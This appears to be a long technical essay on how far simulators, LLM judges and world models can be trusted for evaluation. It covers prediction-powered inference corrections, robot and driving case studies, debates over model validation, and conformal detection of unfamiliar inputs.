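If two simulators give different success rates for the same policy, and the difference is too large to be chance, at least one of them is wrong. For *n* simulators with estimates xᵢ, an average estimate x̄ and a true value *T*,

mean of (xᵢ − T)² = (x̄ − T)² + mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The last term is the spread among the simulators, which anyone can calculate without knowing *T*. The typical error of a single simulator is at least as large as this spread and can be much larger. If three simulators estimate success rates of 78, 80 and 82 percent, their spread is under 2 points, but if the real rate is 60 percent, they are all wrong by about 20 points.

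Disagreement can also flag unfamiliar inputs. Models fitted to the same data have to give similar answers near those data, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, the two drag laws for the falling basketball nearly agree up to 60 metres, the height of the fitted drop, but differ by about 0.3 seconds at 100 metres. A modeller who ran both would know that the data do not determine the answer there. Running two programs that both used the wrong law would not reveal the problem, because they would give the same wrong time.

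The trained copies of the fly's visual system predicted different preferred directions of motion for the T4c cell, which was a useful warning of this kind. An agent's scores on τ-bench also changed when a different model played the customer.

In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the majority was right on 63.1% of the 681 MNLI items where at least one judge disagreed, and on 90.9% of the 319 where all nine agreed. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to which items a person should check first. But the judges were still wrong on about one in eleven of the items they agreed on. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on only about one unanimous item in 5,000.

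## Correcting a simulation with a small real sample

A few real trials can reveal an error that all the simulators share, which would not show up when comparing the simulators with one another. Developers can also use the trials to estimate the average error and subtract it from the results of a much larger simulation. Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction, called the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to the predictions of any machine-learning system, and to medians and regression coefficients as well as averages.

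### The estimator

Let *Y* be the real outcome of a case, for example 1 if an agent succeeds with a person on some task and 0 if it fails. Let *f* be the simulated outcome of the same case. The developer wants θ, the average of *Y* over all cases. Adding and subtracting *f* gives

θ = E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

The average of *f* needs only simulation, so the developer can estimate it from a large number *N* of cheap cases. The average of *Y* − *f* needs both outcomes for the same case, and the developer estimates it from a small number *n* of pairs:

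θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Y(Xⱼ) − f(Xⱼ)]

Here X̃ᵢ are the cases that run only in simulation and Xⱼ are those that run both ways. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, but a bad simulator makes it imprecise. Because the two sets of cases are separate, their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Using the real trials alone gives a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the correction helps only if *Y* − *f* varies less than *Y* does.

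The method also needs cases that exist both in the simulation and in reality. It can be used for a customer-service task, where either a person or a simulated user can play the customer, but not for a neuron in the Blue Brain model, which corresponds to no particular neuron in any rat.

### An agent tested both ways

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated dialogues. The developer draws another 200 tasks at random from the same pool and runs each one twice, once with a person and once with a simulated user. The agent succeeds on 66% of these tasks with people and 78% with simulated users. The simulator overstates the success rate by 12 points on these tasks, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

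The same sum can be written as 66 + (80 − 78) = 68. The human result alone is 66%, but the simulator scored these 200 tasks 2 points lower than the rest of the pool, which suggests that they were slightly harder, so the correction adds 2 points to the human result. The simulation only adjusts for luck in the draw of tasks, and how well it can do so depends on whether the same tasks are hard in the simulation and for people. The totals of 66% and 78% do not show whether they are, since two quite different sets of results could produce them.

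| | Weak match | Close match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds both ways | 120 | 130 |
| Only with the simulated user | 36 | 26 |
| Only with the person | 12 | 2 |
| Fails both ways | 32 | 42 |
| Correlation between the outcomes | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Standard error, corrected estimate | 3.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Standard error, 200 human results alone | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

In the weak match, *Y* − *f* is −1 on 36 tasks, +1 on 12 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 48/200 − 0.12² = 0.226, almost the same as the variance of the human results, 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, so the 10,000 simulated dialogues add no precision. In the close match, the variance is 28/200 − 0.12² = 0.126, and the developer would need about 350 human conversations to get the same precision without the simulator. More simulation would hardly help in either case. Running a million dialogues instead of 10,000 would reduce the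 standard error of the close match by only 0.03 percentage points.

A constant bias does not harm this correction. If a robot simulator scores every attempt exactly 0.15 higher than in reality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the differences between simulated and real scores are all equal, so their variance is zero and the correction removes the error completely. A simulated user that produces the right average of 66% has no bias, but if its successes fall on tasks at random, correcting with it would raise the standard error to 4.8 points.

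Part of the mismatch between paired outcomes comes from chance within a single run. The developer can reduce the simulator's share of this at little expense by running each task many times in simulation and averaging the outcomes. If chance makes up half the variance of the simulated outcomes, averaging raises the correlation in the weak match from 0.43 to about 0.61.

### Applying only part of the correction

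Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that with plentiful simulation the full correction beats real data alone only if Var(f) is less than twice the covariance of *Y* and *f*. In the example, this means a correlation above about 0.44, which the weak match just misses. *PPI++* (2023) avoids such losses by adding a weight λ:

θ̂(λ) = (mean of real outcomes) + λ · (mean of f over the N cases − mean of f over the n pairs)

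A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight for the weak match is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 67% with a standard error of 3.0 points, so even that simulator is of some use. At the best weight, the variance is

Var(Y)/n · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between *Y* and *f*. With unlimited simulation, then, the share of real trials saved is ρ². A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them, 0.7 about half and 0.9 about four fifths. For yes-or-no outcomes and a random sample, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method can do better, as long as it uses only the scores and not other features of the cases.

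The developer must estimate the best weight from the same few pairs, which reduces precision somewhat. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.24 for 20 real trials and 0.07 for 200.

### How to draw the real sample

The correction assumes that the paired cases come from the same population as the simulated ones. The safest procedure, which *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) sets out for robots, is to draw all the cases first and then pick at random those that will get a real trial. A developer who picks the easy cases will measure the simulator's error on those and subtract it from all of them. Unequal sampling is acceptable if the developer knows each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. The 18 τ-bench tasks that people attempted would need such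 weights, because the researchers took equal numbers from each level of difficulty.

Weights don't help if the outcome affects whether anyone records it. If frustrated participants close the window and the testers discard their conversations, the agent will look better than it is, whether or not the testers use a simulator.

The developer must also finish tuning the simulator before looking at the paired sample. If the same conversations are used to tune a simulated user and then to correct it, the simulated user will differ less from real users on those conversations than on new tasks. Song and colleagues showed this problem with house prices predicted from satellite images, where reusing the training data gave intervals so narrow that they missed the true value too often. The developer can still use all the data by holding out one part at a time for the test, as with the Blue Brain synapse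 recordings.

### Savings in robot and driving tests

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They then took a policy trained only to pick up a tomato and tested it on these objects, both in reality and in a physics simulator. A grasp without a successful release earned partial credit.

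With 60 of the objects as the paired sample and 700 more simulated ones, the correlation averaged 0.72. The confidence interval for the policy's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than 25% of the hardware trials. The formula above gives a possible saving of about 52%. The method saved less partly because it always applied the full correction, and partly because its intervals are wider so that they are guaranteed to hold for small samples.

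Results for a second, general-purpose policy called π₀ show where such correlations can come from. When the objects started from any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When the team left out the fourth position, which was the hardest both in reality and in simulation, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. So the simulator had apparently predicted little except that the fourth position was hard. The team could probably have gained much of the same precision without a simulator by giving each position a fixed share of the real trials.

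The extra simulated objects are another weak point. They came from public libraries of 3D models rather than the toy collection, although the team removed kinds of object with no real counterpart. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the toys, the estimate will be too high for the toys. No real trial tested whether the simulator's error is the same for both sets of objects.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger reduction in the number of real samples needed for driving. The method trains a second model to predict the real measurement from the simulated one and from features of the scene. It uses some of the pairs to train this model and the rest for the correction. With correlations above 0.9, this cut the variance by up to 82.9%, so 138 real samples gave an estimate as precise as 807 would have without the correction.

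Better scoring can reduce the number of hardware trials needed by as much as a simulator does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that grading partial progress and stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient cut hardware trials by about 45%. Establishing one difference between policies took 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring and 18 with graded scores.

### Language-model judges and survey respondents

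A language model judge, which grades another model's answers, can serve as *f*, with human or expert grades as *Y*. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many answers it grades. High agreement alone does not make a judge useful, since a judge that approves every answer will agree with most of the true grades when the evaluated model is good.

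In the paper's tests on two benchmarks, the largest possible reduction in labels exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The earlier studies it reviews rarely reduced the number of human labels needed by more than a third. The limit of one half matters most for new models that are better than any available judge. It does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

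Simulated survey respondents have saved even less. *The Mixed Subjects Design*, by the sociologists Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), proposed treating people's answers as the gold standard and a language model's answers as possibly informative. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, by Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), tested such corrections on three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Four fairly small language models answered as particular people, based on details such as age, income and, in some versions, earlier answers. Depending on the method, the uncorrected averages were off by 35% to 86%. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

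A random sample of 100 people would also give an unbiased estimate without any language model, so the correction should be judged by how much precision it adds. The gain was between 1% and 14%, so at best 100 human answers with the correction were as precise as 114 without it. The tuned weights averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the estimates came almost entirely from the people. With the full correction, the 100 answers were only as precise as 57 to 68 uncorrected ones, depending on the method. By the formula above, even the best result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between a person's answer and the model's guess. A low correlation is to be expected, because age and income don't determine what somebody ate yesterday.

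Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting it. The error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites another fine-tuning method that cut the real data needed by 53% to 69%, but fine-tuning alone does not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

| Test | Correlation | Largest possible saving (ρ²) | Real trials or labels saved |
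|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, driving | Above 0.9 | Above 81% | Up to 83% |
| Badithela and colleagues, tomato policy | 0.72 | 52% | Over 25% |
| The same, π₀ from four positions | 0.59 | 35% | Over 20% |
| The same, π₀ from three positions | −0.05 | 0% | None |
| Dorner and colleagues, judge no better than the model | At most 0.71 | 50% | At most 50%, by proof |
| Krsteski and colleagues, tuned weight | – | – | 1% to 12% |

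### What the correction does not cover

The correction applies to only one quantity, so an agent's corrected success rate doesn't measure its consistency over eight attempts (pass^8) unless people also attempt each paired task eight times. An average is also of little use for assessing rare disasters, and Luo and colleagues say that validating a vehicle requires separate work on extreme cases.

The correction also applies only to the population it was measured on. Suppose the simulator's estimate in the worked example is 4 points too high for customers who have their order number and 24 points too high for those who don't. If 60% have the number, the average error is the measured 12 points. If the share later falls to 30%, the average error rises to 18 points, and the old correction leaves the estimate 6 points too high. Even when the population stays the same, a correction can increase the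 error for a subgroup. In the diet survey, applying the same correction to men and women reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

The correction also changes only the final number and leaves the simulator as it was, whereas recordings from a few neurons change the network model they constrain. A developer who reads the simulated conversations to find out why the agent fails will still see complaints from customers who are unusually polite. Krsteski and colleagues likewise note that individual answers remain biased after the correction, which matters to anyone who wants to ask the simulated respondents follow-up questions.

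The most tempting mistake is to reuse a correction for a new version of the system. The robot judge that passes a quarter of all failures gives an old policy with a real success rate of 20% a score of 40%, and a new policy with a real rate of 80% a score of 85%. The old policy's score therefore needs a correction of −20 points, and the new policy's needs −5. Applying the old policy's correction to the new one gives 65% instead of 80%. If both scores are reduced by 20 points, they are still 45 points apart, as they were before the correction, when the real difference is 60. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns for this reason that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one.

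*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, therefore advises rechecking the correction whenever the policy or the conditions change. The number of new trials needed depends on the case, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal threshold for consumer panels. For the agent in the example, 200 new human conversations would take about 30 hours of participants' time at the pace of the τ-bench study.

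## How far trust extends beyond the tested cases

Developers cannot collect new conversations every time an agent or its customers change, so they rely on simulations in untested conditions. Earth scientists have long disagreed about whether that is justified. Governments, for example, use groundwater models to judge whether a nuclear waste site will stay safe long after anyone can check.

### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

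*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, and that observations can at best partly confirm it. The paper uses "verify" to mean "prove true", which is much more than checking that a program solves its equations. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) says engineers can do that check with a high degree of confidence, and describes validation as the main bottleneck.

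The argument assumes that natural systems are open, so things outside the model can change the result. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person goes out because their mother has died. The statement was incomplete rather than false. Groundwater models are incomplete too, because hydrologists measure rock properties at a few places and usually on a much smaller scale than the blocks in the model. Hydrologists would have to mine out the whole site to know those properties perfectly.

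The premise that natural systems are open is true, but it applies to every claim about the natural world, as Oreskes and colleagues accept. Next-day temperature forecasts are usually close, even though the weather is an open system. Openness rules out proving that a model is true, but we can't use it to distinguish reliable models from unreliable ones.

Underdetermination, their next premise, matters only if the competing models give different answers to the question at hand. The three synapse models, for example, predicted different effects for the drug but the same total conductance.

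Oreskes and colleagues also warn that it is a logical fallacy to conclude that a model is correct because it matches the data. A person who stays home whenever it rains may also be home on a dry day, and a wrong model may likewise match the data. But a match can still be good evidence if a wrong model would rarely produce it. Oreskes and colleagues agree that a model becomes more probable as it matches more numerous and more varied observations. On this point, they mostly object to the words "verified" and "validated", which suggest a yes-or-no answer.

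Their strongest premise is that a good match with the past does not guarantee a good prediction, because small errors can grow over time and the system itself can change. They cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared earlier predictions with what happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, and several had been fitted to short records that missed much of the natural range of conditions. A method that works up to 45% of the time could plausibly fail five times in a row, but this is still a poor result.

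Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists and other modellers called validation essential, some called it impossible, and some said it can only ever have a negative result. Part of the disagreement is about what a validated model is supposed to be. Instead of claiming that a model is true, a modeller can make a bounded claim, for example that it predicts the water level in certain wells to within half a metre for five years if pumping continues at today's rate. The conditions in such a claim are the model's operating envelope. Climate scientists did something similar with their latest generation of models. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference talk, they gave some models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

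The hydrologist C. F. Tsang proposed validating models for a particular process, site or range of uses. Oreskes and colleagues objected that the model's parts would still be underdetermined, and that modellers could relax the required accuracy until the model met it. The first objection has little force against a claim about only the model's output. The second is serious, and the best protection is to set the required accuracy before the test, preferably with the people an error would harm.

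### When a step beyond the data is justified

Even a bounded claim covers cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a carmaker measures stopping distances of 18.8, 25.9 and 34.0 metres at 40, 50 and 60 km/h. A straight line fits all three to within about 0.3 metres. The usual braking law fits them too:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* the driver's reaction time (1 second) and *a* the deceleration (8 metres per second squared).

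| Speed | Straight line | Braking law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 22.5 m | 22.3 m | 0.2 m |
| 55 km/h | 30.1 m | 29.9 m | 0.2 m |
| 80 km/h | 49.1 m | 53.1 m | 4.0 m |
| 120 km/h | 79.5 m | 102.8 m | 23.3 m |

The carmaker's choice of model hardly matters at 45 and 55 km/h, because there are measurements at both lower and higher speeds. At 120 km/h, a driver who relied on the straight-line model and braked 90 metres before a stationary truck would hit it.

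Predicting between tested points, or interpolation, is usually safe if nothing changes abruptly between them. In the Blue Brain simulations, the switch from bursts to irregular firing happened within a narrow range of calcium concentrations, so tests at 1 and 2 mM would not have shown where it was. When many things vary at once, a new case is also less likely to fall within the tested range. If a kitchen has 20 independent features, and each has a 90% chance of being within the range a robot has been tested on, only about 12% of kitchens will be within the range on all 20.

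A known mechanism can justify trusting a simulation outside the tested range. The braking law is the better guide at 120 km/h because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, at any speed. But the mechanism has to stay the same. On a wet road, tyres that grip at 60 km/h may slide on a film of water at 120, and then the braking law is wrong too. Learned world models rarely have this justification, because someone would first have to show that the network has learned the mechanism. The model trained on planetary orbits predicted them but showed no sign of having learned the Newtonian forces behind them.

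People who don't know the mechanism can rely on a simulation's record in earlier cases that also went beyond what had been tested. Weather services have a record that grows every day, and OpenAI can build one by comparing its forecasts of a model's behaviour with what happens after release. A short record is weak evidence, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). The earlier cases must also be similar to the new one, because a robot simulator that has worked in ten new kitchens may still fail in a hospital.

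### From an ordinary exit to a bomb threat

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes officials taking a step of this kind. Over 16 months, the researchers built simulations with a university's emergency preparedness team. The officials were sceptical of the first, which showed rumours spreading online, because they had no way to check it. The researchers then simulated the annual graduation ceremony, where they could watch the crowd leave the stadium. In the final version, a language model decides where each of about 13,000 simulated people wants to go and what they tell their group, and fixed rules move them around a map of the stadium.

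When the researchers simulated an ordinary crowd exit, one official said the simulation "mirrored the 20 minutes" of the real exit and gave the team "some baseline trust". The researchers call this a "trust bootstrap". The officials then used the simulation to explore severe weather and bomb threats. In the severe weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave by 23.0%, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. The university began reviewing the feasibility of the exit. The officials also changed their guidance for coordinators and adopted different procedures for different emergencies.

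The match with the ordinary exit is weak support for all this, because many wrong models could also produce a 20-minute exit. The test was also not fully held out. The researchers had watched the ceremony in May 2025 and seen that the worst congestion came from students looking for their families. They added the families to the simulation before the officials judged it in June.

In an emergency, the stadium's layout and the number of people would be the same, but the crowd might behave differently. Frightened people may run, freeze, follow the police or refuse to leave without a relative. The language model might predict some of this, but nobody has checked, and the researchers acknowledge that they never observed a crowd under threat. Simulating an emergency therefore means extrapolating from ordinary departures, when the mechanism may change and there is no record of earlier successes in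 emergencies.

The simulation's movement rules cannot produce a deadly crush at a gate, one of the main dangers in a real evacuation. In the published pseudocode, crowding slows most people to no less than 27% of their normal speed, so the crowd never comes to a standstill. People also leave as soon as they get close to an exit, however many others are leaving at the same moment. Fear affects only where people decide to go, because walking speed depends on mobility, crowding and whether a coordinator is near.

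The result for the new exit is more believable than the simulation as a whole. It compares two simulated evacuations, so some errors will affect both equally, and the exit is close to the worst congestion, so it could plausibly help. The 23.0% figure is less certain because it depends on the movement rules. The university could test the exit fairly easily by opening it at the next ordinary ceremony and comparing the time saved with what the simulation predicts when people leave normally. This would test the effect of a change, which the 20-minute match did not, but it would not show how people behave when they are afraid.

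### A ladder for world models

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for learned world models, based partly on safety standards for road vehicles. A model must satisfy each level before moving to the next.

| Level | What developers may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | Only that the video looks plausible | Scores for image quality and stability over time |
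| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Videos that vary systematically with the commanded action |
| L2, envelope-declared | Results hold in stated conditions and up to a stated rollout length | A declared envelope, reactions that match real behaviour inside it, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
| L3, failure-attributable | Failures at or beyond the edge of the envelope can be traced to the simulator or the policy | Known signs of such failures, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
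| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Inside the envelope, success in simulation predicts success in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Epona and Vista, the same model that rarely generated collisions. They used 400 clips, each with a commanded path for one of eight manoeuvres, such as a left curve or a stop. They then used an existing network to estimate the car's path from each generated video. On real clips, its estimates were off by 0.77 metres on average.

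| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video, standard score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with a score more sensitive to motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Commanded manoeuvre carried out | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest rollout with an average error under 1.8 m, half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista had the better images, but Epona followed the actions much better. Vista's lead on the standard image score was small, and Epona was slightly ahead on a third score, which compares the paths of generated and real cars. The researchers generated Epona's videos themselves but took Vista's from an earlier benchmark. Two models are too few to tell how often the one with better images follows actions less well, but a developer who chose between these two by their images would have picked the wrong one for testing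 policies.

Both models reached L1, which is a low bar. Vista passed although it carried out only a third of the manoeuvres, because guessing would have got only one in eight right. Neither model satisfied all of L2. The test of rollout length compared the generated car's path with the commanded path, not with a real car's path, and neither model had a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

L3 may be the hardest level to reach. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Frontier* that when an agent plans with a world model and fails, records of its behaviour may not show whether the agent or the model was at fault. Suppose a robot has to find a cup, and its world model wrongly shows two drawers as empty, so it opens neither. If the cup is in the top drawer, the model is to blame, because the robot would have looked there had the model shown the cup. If the cup is in the bottom drawer, which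 the robot's planner never searches, better predictions would not have helped. The records are identical in both cases, and only opening the drawers shows which one occurred. Oefinger and colleagues suggest using records of real failures for L3, but by the same reasoning developers will also need to try actions the agent did not choose.

### Is the gap to reality immeasurable?

Oefinger and colleagues write that a generative model's gap to reality is "immeasurable" because the model generates futures for which no recording exists. L4 requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes, which contradicts their claim if both refer to the same gap.

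Nobody can record what would have happened if a driver who braked had swerved instead, so a world model's prediction for that moment can't be checked directly. Developers can, however, make new recordings by running a policy both in the world model and on a real robot, as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team did. This lets them measure the gap between the model and reality where they can run real trials, but the gap is unknown elsewhere. Hand-written simulators also predict futures that nobody has recorded, but engineers can test their parts separately and use physical laws to justify trusting them beyond the tested cases.

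The correlation required for L4 is also the wrong measurement for some decisions, because it can be high despite a constant error or missed crashes. The strict order of the levels is debatable too, and Oefinger and colleagues say it still needs testing. Several robot studies have measured correlations with real trials without a detector for unfamiliar inputs or a way of attributing failures. Under the ladder's rules, that evidence does not count towards L4, though it is surely useful for choosing between similar policies in similar scenes.

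### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One way to build the detector that L2 requires is conformal prediction, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The developer first chooses a score that should be higher for stranger inputs, such as the distance between an image and the most similar training image. The next step is to calculate the score for *n* familiar cases that played no part in training. To limit false alarms to a share α, the developer sorts these scores and sets the threshold at number

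k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 cases and α = 5%, the threshold is the 190th score. The detector flags any new input that scores higher.

If the new input comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags the input only if its score ranks in the top ten, which happens 5% of the time. This holds for any score and any distribution of inputs.

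The guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar inputs. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy it and miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones. How many unfamiliar inputs a detector catches therefore depends on the score it uses. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the world model's uncertainty to detect failures of a two-armed robot. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty is different from unfamiliarity. A model can be unsure about a familiar scene, such as a cup balanced on an edge, and confident about one unlike anything in its training data. No score can perfectly separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs if they overlap, though *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection is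 possible when they are far enough apart.

False alarms also add up over a rollout. If the detector checks each of 40 steps with a 5% false-alarm rate per step, and its errors are independent, it will flag 87% of familiar episodes. The developer can avoid this by giving each whole episode a single score.

Conformal prediction can also put a margin around a world model's predictions, wide enough to contain the real outcome 90% of the time. This guarantee fails when a new policy chooses different actions. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested the guarantee with 192 short movements of a real robot arm. They set the margins using a sample of mostly small movements, then applied them to a sample of mostly large ones, which the world model predicted less well. The margins contained the real outcome only 55.0% of the time.

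Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resembled the new sample raised this to 90.9%, but made the 500 cases only about as informative as 73. Reweighting works only if the same action in the same situation still has the same range of outcomes, and if the old data include every kind of case the new policy will encounter. Both conditions held by design, because Mittal and Gupta drew both samples from the same 192 movements. A developer with a new policy on a real robot would have to argue for the first condition and might find that the second is false. The guarantee also covers only one step of a rollout.

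A planner can avoid unfamiliar inputs by choosing actions that stay near the training data. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) uses a detector to do this for a robot. An evaluator can't, because the policy under test chooses the actions. When the policy leads to unfamiliar inputs, the evaluator can only refuse to give a result. The report should include these refusals because they leave the overall success rate uncertain. If a simulator accepts 80% of the test cases and the policy succeeds in 90% of those, its success rate over all the cases could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, even if every simulated result is correct.
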